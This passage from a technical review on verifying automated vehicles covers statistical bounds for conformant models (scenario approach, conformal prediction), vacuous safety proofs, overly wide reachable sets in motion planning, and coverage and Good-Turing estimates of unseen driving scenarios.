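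In a 2026 study, Lützow and colleagues used software called ConfID to fit models of a simulated quadrotor to 200 recordings under different conformance relations. The reachset-conformant model reproduced none of the unseen runs as whole sequences, because the fitting method allowed the deviations used to match one time step to contradict those used for the next. The trace-conformant model reproduced 97 per cent of them with sets only 1 per cent larger, and fitting it was faster. Simulation conformance needed sets 67 per cent larger. On this evidence, trace conformance is the better default even for a collision proof, since it gives a stronger result with almost no increase in set size.

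ConfID fits a linear approximation of the model and then widens the full model to allow for the approximation error. Without this widening, the quadrotor model's coverage under simulation conformance fell from about 90 to 70 per cent as the disturbances grew. The widened model covered about 96 per cent of unseen cases, but its sets were 7 to 30 per cent larger. A related mistake is to fit the model with one method of computing reachable sets and verify it with a tighter one, because points that were inside the sets during fitting may then be outside them during the proof.

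### A test on a real car

Lützow and Althoff also fitted a model to EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, using 84 recordings of six time steps each. They then checked the model on 304 other recordings of ten steps each. With the car's dimensions given, the reachable sets contained 98.9 per cent of the new measurements. When the program also had to estimate the dimensions, the figure fell to 93.6 per cent.

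Those percentages count measurements, but a proof requires the whole run to stay inside the model's sets. If each time step counts as one measurement, about 33 of 3,040 lay outside the first model's sets. These could have come from as few as 4 runs or as many as 33, so between 89 and 99 per cent of the runs were entirely inside.

Multiplying the fitted widths by 1.2 raised the two figures to 99.2 and 97.6 per cent, and tripling the widths brought every measurement inside. Lützow and Althoff take the need for a factor of three as a sign of outliers and suggest that removing them would also help. Removing a point is reasonable if a log shows that a sensor failed, but an engineer who removes one just because it is far from the prediction discards the best evidence that the model is too narrow. The 304 recordings also no longer count as fresh data once the engineer has used them to choose the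 factor of three.

Even a perfect score would not have proved that the set contains all of the car's behaviour. Lützow and Althoff point out that an engineer can check conformance for a finite number of samples but cannot use them to prove it in general. One valid measurement outside the set is enough to refute conformance, and the next one could fall outside no matter how many earlier ones fell inside.

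### How many recordings are enough

Statistical methods can bound the probability that the next run will fall outside the set. The 2024 paper gives no such bound, but ConfID does, using the *scenario approach*, in which a "scenario" is a single random sample, here one recording.

Suppose an engineer fits $d$ widths to $N$ recordings. In a convex problem such as this linear program, at most $d$ recordings hold the solution in place, and removing any of the others changes nothing. Now add one more recording from the same source. It can lie outside the set fitted to the first $N$ only if it is among the $d$ or fewer that hold the set fitted to all $N+1$ in place. Each recording is equally likely to be the last one, so the chance of this is at most

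$$\frac{d}{N+1}$$

If the theory's conditions were met, this would guarantee for EDGAR, with 16 widths and 84 recordings, that on average at least 81 per cent of new recordings of the same length lie entirely inside the set.

This guarantee is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky data set could give a worse model. A stronger guarantee limits the risk of that as well. With confidence at least $1-\beta$, a new recording falls outside with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if

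$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

A simpler formula is sufficient for this, though it asks for more recordings than necessary:

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

Suppose the engineer fits four widths, for braking strength, brake delay, speed error and position error. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives $200 \times (13.8155 + 4) = 3{,}563.1$, so 3,564 recordings are enough. The exact condition requires only about 2,130.

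In words, a new recording falls outside the set at most 1 per cent of the time, if it comes from the same source as the others. The chance that the engineer's data were too unrepresentative for this to be true is at most one in a million. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The fitting problem is convex, as a linear program always is.
- The recordings are independent of each other and come from the same source as future runs.
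- The problem has a unique solution, which a rule for breaking ties can ensure, and meets a mild technical condition on the constraints.
- The test cases used to measure the size of the reachable sets are separate from the recordings used in the fit.

A whole recording counts as one sample, however many measurements it contains, because successive measurements of the same stop aren't independent. Cutting one long drive into 3,564 consecutive pieces wouldn't produce 3,564 independent samples.

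Lützow and colleagues checked the theory by fitting a pendulum model 2,400 times to different sets of 50 to 200 simulated recordings. Only 5 fits covered less than the level guaranteed with 99 per cent confidence, while the theory allows up to 24. They also fitted models to measurements from an industrial robot, and the trace-conformant model reproduced about 98 per cent of unseen recordings. These were excerpts from the same 34 trajectories as the recordings used for fitting, so this was a fair test of the guarantee but not of how the model would do on a new task.

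A 1 per cent miss rate is also high in traffic. In the driving data used earlier to bound the lead car's braking, a lead car slowed down about 20 times an hour. A set that misses 1 per cent of these events would fail about once every five hours. By the simple formula, reducing that to once in a thousand hours with the same four widths and the same confidence would require about 734,000 recorded events, or some 36,000 hours of driving.

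### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a similar guarantee by ranking recordings. The engineer builds a model from some of the data and sets aside $n$ other recordings. Each recording's score is the smallest factor by which the model's uncertainty must be multiplied for the model to contain that recording. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and multiplies the uncertainty by the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$.

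If a new recording comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The recording therefore stays inside the enlarged set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With 99 recordings set aside and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the engineer uses the largest score, and the enlarged set contains at least 99 per cent of new recordings on average.

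The method doesn't need a convex problem, so it also works for a neural network. It formally requires the recordings to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is slightly weaker than independence.

The average hides a good deal of variation here too. With 99 recordings set aside, there can be a chance of up to $0.99^{99}$, or 37 per cent, that the resulting set misses more than 1 per cent of new runs. The table gives the number of recordings needed for 99 per cent coverage, on average and with a one-in-a-million risk of falling short:

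| What the engineer fits | On average | With confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| One scaling factor (conformal prediction) | 99 | 1,375 |
| Four widths (scenario approach) | 399 | about 2,130 |

The first row leaves out the recordings needed to build the model. When the amount of data is fixed, splitting it between building the model and calibration can be a disadvantage. In the quadrotor experiment, the scenario approach used all 200 recordings to fit 16 widths, while the conformal version kept only 12 for calibration. Both guaranteed about 92 per cent coverage on average, but the scenario approach guaranteed at least 90 per cent with confidence 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the conformal version. Over 50 repetitions, ConfID's coverage never fell below 90 per cent, whereas the conformal version's did in up to 12. The scenario approach therefore seems preferable when the fit is convex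 and involves few quantities.

### When the next run comes from a different source

Both guarantees depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones. If engineers design their tests to push the system to its limits, the guarantees still hold, but they apply to runs drawn from that test programme, which may differ from ordinary use.

Suppose an engineer has recorded runs only on dry roads and has a scenario set that misses 1 per cent of dry runs. If 5 per cent of later driving is on ice, as many as $0.95 \times 1 + 5 = 5.95$ per cent of all runs could fall outside the set. More recordings on dry roads could reduce the share from dry runs but not the 5 per cent from icy ones. Conformal prediction has the same problem because it assumes that a new run's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of recorded scores, which isn't true of an icy run ranked among dry ones.

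A new controller also changes how other drivers behave, so recordings made around the old controller provide no guarantee for the new one.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) studied a software change on a brake test bench. They recorded eight stops at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. A model with six widths fitted to six of the stops also enclosed the other two. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded a ninth stop. The brake pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the model's sets no longer fully covered it.

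The two successful predictions are weak evidence. Both stops were on dry surfaces, and each of their conditions had already appeared separately among the other six stops. With six widths ($d$) and six recordings ($N$), the formula $1 - d/(N+1)$ guarantees average coverage of only 14 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 599 recordings. The researchers had also fitted the model's nominal values to the same six stops, although their method calls for separate data. They acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more test cases, with varying commands.

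Their repair is to update the uncertainty set $\mathcal{W}$ and leave the model's equations alone, using a recursive method from 2025. The new set $\mathcal{W}'$ must explain the new recordings and satisfy

$$\mathcal{W}' \supseteq \lambda\,\mathcal{W}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much of what the old data required is kept in the update, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. Lützow and colleagues chose 0.99 for the brakes. The update raised one pressure width from 1.30 to 1.71 and the torque width from 0.27 to 0.73. The updated model then enclosed the ninth stop.

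It was bound to do so, because the program had fitted it to that stop. A proper check would need a tenth stop that the program had not used for fitting. Repeated updates with $\lambda = 0.99$ can also reduce the model's coverage of rare events. If new recordings fit within a smaller width, the width can shrink by 1 per cent at each update, so 69 updates could halve it, even if the event that first required it is still possible.

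The same condition applies when engineers test components separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that reachset-conformant models of components combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. Their proof allows feedback loops if each input depends only on earlier outputs, which also made the lane-keeping contracts sound. The possible misses add up, so the combined guarantee has the same form, with $d$ counting the widths of all components. For their combined model of hydraulics and friction, with 21 widths and eight recordings, the formula gives a negative number and so no guarantee.

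Each component must also have been tested with inputs like those it receives in the complete system. If a supplier has tested a brake unit only with smooth pressure commands, its guarantee does not cover a car whose software sends abrupt ones.

Immediately after a change, there may be no new recordings to fit. Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the uncertainty by a margin based on engineering judgement and repeating the safety analysis. They note that this gives no statistical guarantee until enough new measurements are available. For a new driving controller, engineers can only collect these measurements by driving the car among other drivers, and until they have enough, the safety analysis depends on how well they estimated the margin.

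## Testing whether the set is too narrow or too wide

An engineer who sets a margin by judgement can err in either direction. If the scenario set is too narrow, it may leave out the dangerous cases, and the proof then succeeds even for a faulty controller. If the set is too wide, it contains behaviour that no driver would show, and the car may find no action that is safe against all of it. An overly narrow set is harder to notice than an overly wide one, because its proof looks like any other, while an overly wide set becomes obvious once the car fails to move.

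### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof is *vacuous* if it succeeds because its assumptions exclude every case in which the system could fail. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the example of requiring a system to eventually grant every request. A system meets this requirement if nobody ever sends it a request.

Beer and colleagues, quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), found that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuous passes.

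A vehicle model can exclude the dangerous cases even when every assumption in it looks reasonable. This mistake is harder to notice than the one in the modified cruise control, which passed its check because one assumption plainly excluded a driver who accelerates in unsafe conditions.

### An obstacle that gets out of the way

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, built a model of this kind, in which an automated car has to stop before an obstacle in its lane. Let $x$ and $v$ be the car's position and speed, $x_c$ the obstacle's position and $b$ a braking rate. The model repeats four steps:

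1. The environment places the obstacle anywhere that is at least a braking distance ahead, so $x_c - x \ge v^2/2b$.
2. The ordinary driving software requests any acceleration between $-b$ and $a_{\max}$.
3. A safety controller accepts the request if the car couldn't pass the obstacle in the next $T$ seconds even at full acceleration, that is, if $x_c - x \ge vT + \frac{1}{2}a_{\max}T^2$. Otherwise it brakes harder than $b$.
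4. The car moves for at most $T$ seconds.

The assumption in step 1 seems fair, since no car can stop for an obstacle that appears right in front of it. The fault is in step 3. The controller checks that the car won't pass the obstacle in this round, but it doesn't check that the car can still stop afterwards.

Suppose $T = 1$ s, $b = 3$ m/s² and $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s². The car is standing still and the obstacle is 1 metre ahead. Full acceleration would take the car exactly 1 metre, so the controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car has covered 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.1 metres it would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't do, so a real car would hit the obstacle.

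In the model, however, step 1 now repeats. The braking distance at 1.8 m/s is 0.54 metres, so the environment must place the obstacle at least 1.44 metres away, and the model contains no run in which the obstacle stays at 1 metre. The assumption was meant to exclude obstacles that appear from nowhere, but it also excludes a wall that was there from the start.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X accepts the proof, and its logic is correct, but the controller is still unsafe. Like the car-following proof, this one uses a loop invariant, a condition that every round preserves. Here the invariant is $x \le x_c$. Each round begins with the obstacle at least a braking distance away. If the controller accepts the request, the car can't pass the obstacle in that round. If it refuses, the car brakes harder than $b$ and stops in time. Either way, $x \le x_c$ still holds at the end of the round.

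Selvaraj and colleagues' check requires the designer to write down which moves the environment must always be free to make. Here the obstacle must be free to stay where it is or to move further away. Call this relation $R$, and let $\zeta$ be the invariant, $s$ the car's state, and $e$ and $e'$ the obstacle's present and next positions. The designer then has to prove

$$\forall s, e, e':\quad \zeta(s,e) \wedge R(e,e') \;\Rightarrow\; \langle \mathit{env} \rangle\,(e = e')$$

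The check requires that the environment model has, from every state that satisfies the invariant, at least one run that makes each of these moves. The invariant $x \le x_c$ fails because a car at 0.9 metres and 1.8 m/s satisfies it, but the obstacle can't then stay at 1 metre.

A stronger invariant, $v^2 \le 2b(x_c - x)$, requires that the car can always stop before the obstacle. It passes the check, but now the proof of the faulty controller fails, as it should. Selvaraj and colleagues then corrected the controller by adding the distance the car needs to stop after the round:

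$$x_c - x \ge vT + \frac{a_{\max}T^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a_{\max}T)^2}{2b}$$

In the example this comes to 1.67 metres, so the car stays where it is. The corrected controller passes the check and has a valid proof with the stronger invariant.

A simpler repair is to let the environment do nothing, whatever the assumption in step 1 requires, so that the obstacle can always stay put. Both repairs depend on the designer thinking of the right moves. If $R$ leaves out obstacles that roll towards the car, the check does not detect the omission.

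A monitor would not have made the faulty design safe because, as Selvaraj and colleagues point out, it would report the broken assumption only after the controller had taken the unsafe action. In the example, that action leaves the car 10 centimetres from the obstacle.

### A controller with nothing to do

In another faulty model, Selvaraj and colleagues kept the same safety controller but assumed that the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one round. Since the obstacle is always at least that far away, the car can't pass it whatever the safety controller does.

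Selvaraj and colleagues check for such mistakes by deleting the safety controller and repeating the proof. In a sound model, some run without the controller breaks the invariant, so the proof should fail. Here it still succeeds, so the original proof established nothing about the controller. Proving that the model has at least one run that meets the requirement would not reveal this mistake. That test detects assumptions that contradict each other and so leave no runs, but this model has plenty of runs.

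They also applied both checks to an existing model of the European Train Control System, and it passed, which they call unsurprising. One train model can't show how common these errors are, but the checks caught both errors they were designed for.

### Checks that need little extra work

A designer can start by looking for an allowed behaviour that nearly causes harm. In the RSS example, a follower 22.1 metres behind the lead car ends up 10 centimetres from it if both drivers do the worst the model allows. If no allowed behaviour brought the cars closer than 15 metres, either some assumption would be excluding the hard cases or the required gap would be longer than necessary.

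A near miss isn't enough evidence, though, because the faulty obstacle model contains one too. The designer has to follow the run for another round, where he would see the obstacle jump.

Another check is to try a controller known to be bad and confirm that the proof fails. In the obstacle model, the proof fails for a controller that never brakes, because the car may start right behind the obstacle and drive through it. An engineer who tried only that controller would wrongly trust the model. The mistake shows up with a controller that brakes one round too late, because the proof still succeeds. Several controllers with small, plausible errors are therefore worth trying.

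The designer can also remove one assumption at a time to see which ones the proof needs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies a similar check to requirements, replacing one part with "false" and checking whether the requirement's meaning changes. In its example, a vehicle must within 10 seconds either exceed a speed of 100 or be at most 10 seconds away from exceeding 80. Deleting the first option changes nothing, because a vehicle above 100 is also above 80.

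In the car-following claim, the proof fails without the limit on the lead car's braking. It still succeeds without the friction assumption, because it uses the follower's braking rate directly, but the list should still include friction to justify that rate. The designer can remove any assumption that the proof doesn't need and that doesn't justify a value the proof uses, and the claim then covers more scenarios. If the proof still succeeds without the automated car's duty to brake within half a second, something else in the model is excluding the dangerous scenarios.

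### How quickly a reachable set grows

Sets that are too wide usually come from looking too far ahead. If another car's acceleration can be anything up to 8 m/s² in either direction, its position after $t$ seconds can differ from the constant-speed prediction by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8 \cdot t^2 = 4t^2 \text{ metres}$$

The uncertainty grows with the square of the time. For a car that starts at 20 m/s, the results are as follows:

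| Time | Uncertainty either side | Possible positions with only the acceleration limit | Possible positions if it also never reverses or accelerates above 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 16 to 24 m | 16 to 22 m |
| 3 s | 36 m | 24 to 96 m | 25 to 66 m |
| 5 s | 100 m | 0 to 200 m | 25 to 110 m |

If the model allows the same acceleration sideways, the car can cross a 3.5-metre lane in just under a second.

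When the software rejects a plan, the designer can look up which behaviour blocks it. The other car would have to reach 60 m/s (216 km/h) to be 200 metres ahead after 5 seconds, or stop and reverse at full power to be back at its starting point. If behaviour like this regularly blocks ordinary plans, the set is too wide.

### Measured cases of over-caution

Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, simulated an automated car whose goal is to drive at 10 m/s in the left lane and pass a car doing 1 m/s in the right lane. The slow car may move left at a random moment. One planner had to find a single trajectory that avoided every position the slow car could reach. It never overtook in 100 runs and averaged 5.02 m/s. Within a few seconds, the slow car's reachable set fills both lanes, although the car can't block both at once.

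Da's alternative planner overtook every time, averaged 9.94 m/s and had no collisions, with the same reachable sets. It plans a separate trajectory $\sigma(f)$ for each possible future $f$, and each trajectory has to be safe only in its own future. The car can't react to something it hasn't yet seen, so with a sensing delay $\delta$ the plans for two futures $f$ and $g$ must satisfy

$$\sigma(f)(t) = \sigma(g)(t) \quad \text{if } f \text{ and } g \text{ are identical up to time } t - \delta$$

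The automated car passes on the left if the slow car stays in its lane, and on the right if the slow car moves left. Da proved that a car following such a strategy avoids collisions in every future the model includes. So the trouble in this case came from requiring a single trajectory to work against all of those futures, not from the set being too wide.

Caution didn't always prevent collisions either. In a difficult merge into dense traffic, the cautious planner collided in 16 per cent of runs and the reactive one in 5 per cent. Da notes, however, that some of the scripted traffic was unrealistic or malicious. Da also wrote both planners and works for QCraft, an automated-driving company, so an independent comparison would be useful. The cautious planner is also a weak stand-in for online verification, which checks only the start of a plan and a fail-safe manoeuvre. Online verification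 might do better in the same test.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared planners on recorded highway traffic:

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Average speed | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted path, no uncertainty | 19.86 m/s | 27.27% | 0.31 m |
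| Any acceleration up to 3 m/s² | 15.75 m/s | 0% | 6.53 m |
| Limits learned from each driver | 19.31 m/s | 0% | 1.48 m |

The "worst case" of 3 m/s² is far below the deceleration that brakes can achieve. Over the planner's 4-second horizon, it gives an uncertainty of 24 metres either side, compared with 64 metres for 8 m/s². Even with this low limit, the car drove 18 per cent slower than with learned limits.

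The learned limits start at 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it, and widen whenever a driver exceeds them. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantees are conditional on these learned sets. If a driver cruises gently for a minute and then brakes hard for the first time, the braking is outside the set, and the guarantees do not apply when they are most needed. The absence of collisions is encouraging but may rest on few runs, since 27.27 per cent is 3 in 11. If there were only 11, a planner that collides in one run out of five would still have about a 9 per cent chance of recording no collisions.

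### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to shorten the prediction horizon. Pek and colleagues verified 4 seconds of driving on the highway and 5 in the city. But the verified period has to include the whole fail-safe manoeuvre. Braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds from 20 m/s and 6 seconds from 130 km/h. After 6 seconds, an assumed acceleration of up to 8 m/s² makes the position uncertain by 144 metres either side. Da also objects that tuning the horizon makes a planner brittle.

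Limits based on traffic rules cover only drivers who obey those rules, and many drivers don't. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed more than 14 million data points and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept the required safety distance. Most of the others deviated only slightly, so a somewhat looser limit would cover many of them.

Frequent recomputation keeps the set small without excluding anyone. In the 0.05 seconds between two planning rounds, an uncertainty of 8 m/s² in another car's acceleration changes its possible position by only a centimetre, and Pek and colleagues report that many initially unsafe plans soon become safe as new measurements arrive. However, this approach requires the car's sensors to keep working. Da concedes that if they fail after the car has made a plan, it needs a trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets, and such a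 trajectory may not exist. A fail-safe trajectory verified in advance covers this case, as long as other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

### How much a proof should assume

Some researchers want a proof to hold against every physically possible behaviour, because any narrower set leaves out something a driver could do. Da replies that a car that can't make progress is no use in practice, and that human drivers handle these situations safely by watching and reacting.

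Both sides make exceptions in practice. Selvaraj and colleagues exclude obstacles that appear directly in front of the car, because no controller could be safe against them, and Da accepts worst-case planning for a car that has lost its sensors. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) combines the two approaches. The car follows an optimistic plan and keeps a backup plan that has been checked against worst-case behaviour, although this worst case still assumes that other drivers obey traffic rules.

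The combination seems right, and it suggests that when a wide set blocks the car, the designer should first let the plan react to what other drivers do, which removes no behaviour from the set. Only if that fails should the designer narrow the set, starting by removing behaviour such as reaching 216 km/h in five seconds. The designer should then repeat the checks for vacuous proofs, because any new assumption could exclude the danger.

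## Estimating what the set still leaves out

The checks for vacuous proofs find only behaviour that the designer has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in cars even when no part is faulty, also requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to gather such evidence with less test driving and finds none that could fully replace the driving. Engineers also use coverage figures, but these depend on a list of things to look for.

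### What a coverage figure counts

A coverage figure is the fraction of the cases someone has decided to look for that appear in the tests, recordings or model. Suppose an engineer divides speeds and gaps into ten intervals each. Eight recordings, each with one speed and one gap, can cover 80 per cent of the speed intervals and of the gap intervals, but at most 8 of the 100 combinations.

| What the figure covers | What the engineer counts |
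|---|---|
| Parameter range | intervals of one quantity, such as speed, that contain a recording |
| Combinations | combinations of such intervals that contain a recording |
| Situation grid | combinations of yes-or-no conditions, such as "a person is present", that occurred in tests |
| Scene graph | road users who fit a known pattern, such as one car following another |
| Database completeness | kinds of real traffic situation that the database contains |

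The last row has an unknown denominator, because nobody has a full list of real traffic situations.

Even when the number of possible scenario classes is known, it grows quickly with the number of features used to define them. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) calculates that $n$ independent yes-or-no features give $2^n$ classes. In its example, three features give eight classes and the recordings contain one of them, so coverage is 12.5 per cent. Twenty features would give more than a million classes, and the $10^{82}$ traffic situations counted earlier came from 63 variables. Engineers therefore keep the list of features short, and the coverage figure depends heavily on which features they choose.

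In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) collected over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, a set of German motorway recordings. They reached 100 per cent coverage under certain conditions, and their method identifies what to add when coverage is lower. A score of 100 per cent means that the scenarios reflect the recordings. De Gelder and his colleagues leave the completeness of the recordings themselves to future research.

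### How a figure reaches 100 per cent

The easiest way to raise coverage is to shorten the list of situations. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) built a grid of 16 situations for a warehouse vehicle from four yes-or-no questions: is it passing through a door, is there an obstacle in its path, is a person present, and is another vehicle present? They used test data to estimate how often each situation changes into another or ends in failure, and a model checker then computed the risk from each starting point.

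In the case study, the researchers assume that the tests never encountered four of the sixteen situations, so they remove those four from the grid. All four have an obstacle in the vehicle's path while it passes through a door. Removing them raises coverage from 75 to 100 per cent without any new tests. For the remaining twelve, the computed probability of failure in fewer than ten steps ranges from 11 to 44 per cent, on the assumption that an obstacle in a doorway is impossible. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can omit rare but critical situations. It would be more cautious to keep the four and assume that they end in failure until tests show otherwise.

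A scene graph can reveal some of what the list lacks. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) draw each traffic scene as a graph, with a node for every road user and links for relations such as "is driving ahead of". They defined 18 common patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the nodes. An engineer can examine the road users in the other 38 per cent and extend the list, but the method cannot find road users who were never recorded.

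The comparison also shows why one example of a pattern is not enough. In a cut-out, a car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal another car in front of it. Cut-outs at intersections appear in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. A checklist that records only whether a pattern occurs would mark this one as covered. One of the collisions that König and colleagues found in the highway planner required both a cut-out and hard braking by the next car, and six examples could easily miss that combination.

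*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) comes close to demonstrating the limits of coverage with its own benchmark. Its program generator describes a scene by each road user's manoeuvre and position relative to the automated car, which gives 3,232 possible descriptions for two other cars and a pedestrian. The researchers chose 100 of these so that each of the rest differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven attributes. The chosen descriptions scored 100 per cent on all four coverage measures, which count manoeuvres, positions and combinations of the two.

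Yet Chang and colleagues point out that such scenarios leave out a lead car that brakes as hard as it can. The generator can specify that a car is "ahead" and "lane following" but not how hard it brakes, which the car-following proof has to bound.

They therefore added 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based planner's average violation score rose from 0.13 on the common scenarios to 0.47 on the new ones, on a scale from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken). But a planner trained by reinforcement learning did better on the new scenarios in scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, where its score fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

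A list can also come from observed conflicts. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) labels driving scenes with 95 types of conflict from a US study of human drivers. Such a list is a better starting point than an invented one, but it may lack conflicts that arise only around automated cars.

A type that isn't on the list appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of any of these figures. Coverage can therefore be 100 per cent however many types the list omits.

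### The chance that the next encounter is new

The recordings contain evidence about what is missing. If many types have appeared only once, it was partly luck that they appeared at all, and other types that are just as rare have probably not appeared yet. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this idea into an estimate while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

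Suppose an engineer has recorded $n$ encounters with other road users and assigned each one a type. The estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type follows in four steps:

1. Imagine that the next encounter has already happened, so there are $n+1$ in all.
2. The last one is of a new type exactly when its type occurs only once among the $n+1$.
3. If the order carries no information, each encounter is equally likely to be the last. The chance that the last one is new is therefore the expected number of types that occur exactly once, divided by $n+1$.
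4. The engineer has only $n$ encounters, but one more hardly changes the result when $n$ is large.

With $\Phi_1$ for the number of types that occur exactly once in the recordings, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

The bound from the scenario approach used the same step of asking which recording came last.

For example, suppose an engineer has 4,000 recorded encounters, and 12 types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is $12/4{,}000 = 0.003$, or 0.3 per cent. At 10 encounters an hour, a new type would appear about once every 33 hours.

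A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 100,000 encounters a day, and about 300 would be of types missing from the recordings. Engineers sometimes plot the number of types found against the number of encounters and stop collecting when this *saturation curve* looks flat. The Good-Turing estimate is the slope at the end of the curve, and a slope of three new types per thousand encounters would look almost flat on most charts.

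The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error can be as large as about $0.62/n$ in the worst case. For 4,000 encounters, this is a typical error of 1.2 percentage points, four times the estimate itself. The error is usually smaller when few types are rare. If $\Phi_2$ types occur exactly twice, an approximate standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\Phi_1 + 2\Phi_2}}{n}$$

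With 5 such types, this is 0.12 percentage points. The range within two standard errors is from one new type every 19 hours to one every 150 hours.

One recording may also be too few to bound a type's behaviour. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum, although it applies the method to sensing devices rather than driving. In the example, the chance that the next encounter is of a type seen exactly once is about $2\Phi_2/n$, or 0.25 per cent. When the unseen types are added, about 0.55 per cent of encounters would be of types recorded at most once.

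### What the estimate assumes

Like the guarantees for fitted models, the estimate requires recorded and future encounters to come independently from the same source. Driving the same route repeatedly can make the estimate too low. If a test car passes the same unusual roadworks 50 times, that type of encounter isn't counted among those seen only once, although a car on varied routes might have met it only once.

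The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer divides encounters into types. With six broad types, none is likely to occur exactly once in 4,000 encounters, so the estimate would probably be zero. If the engineer distinguishes every centimetre of distance, all 4,000 encounters may be unique, which would make the estimate 100 per cent.

Ideally, the scenario set would include or exclude each type of encounter as a whole. In practice, an encounter of a familiar type can break one of the model's assumptions, as when a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and the model assumes at least 15. An encounter of a new type, such as one with a horse-drawn carriage, may stay within all the bounds. The engineer should therefore also check the recorded encounters directly against the model. If none of 4,000 independent encounters falls outside it, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than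 0.075 per cent of all encounters from the same source do, provided the engineer didn't use these recordings to set the bounds.

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the unseen types as a group. The engineer can't use it to determine whether those types include a falling mattress or how often one falls.

### Applying such estimates to driving

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a related method based on the coupon collector's problem. The problem is to work out how many football stickers someone has to buy to complete an album when each sticker comes at random. Here the stickers are scenario types. Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical unseen type with probability $p$ and compute how many samples are needed to see every type at least once.

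If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, the calculation is simple. The chance of missing it in $S$ independent samples is $(1-p)^S$, which falls to 5 per cent when $S$ is about $3/p$. Their simulations gave similar figures for most of the distributions they tried:

| Probability of the hypothetical type | Samples needed for 95 per cent confidence | Driving time at 10 encounters an hour |
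|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 300 hours |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | 3,000 hours |
| 0.00001 | about 333,000 | 33,300 hours |

The simple formula gives 300,000 for the last row, so the simulated figure looks about 11 per cent too high. Either way, the fleet of 1,000 cars would meet a type this rare about once a day.

Rare known types increase the number of samples needed. One of the distributions represents city traffic with 30 types, the rarest with a probability of 0.0001. The 50,000 samples from it were enough for 95 per cent confidence of seeing all types, including a hypothetical one with a probability of 0.001, but 99 per cent confidence would have taken about 62,000. The 4,000 encounters in the earlier example would be far too few. Each of the 12 types seen once has an estimated probability of 1 in 4,000, so seeing all of them with 95 per cent confidence would take about 22,000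 encounters.

Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions. The fourth comes from real driving, but earlier researchers had defined its six types by hand and fitted the data to them, so no new types could be discovered. The study is therefore useful for planning how much data to collect, but it doesn't show that any real catalogue of scenarios is complete.

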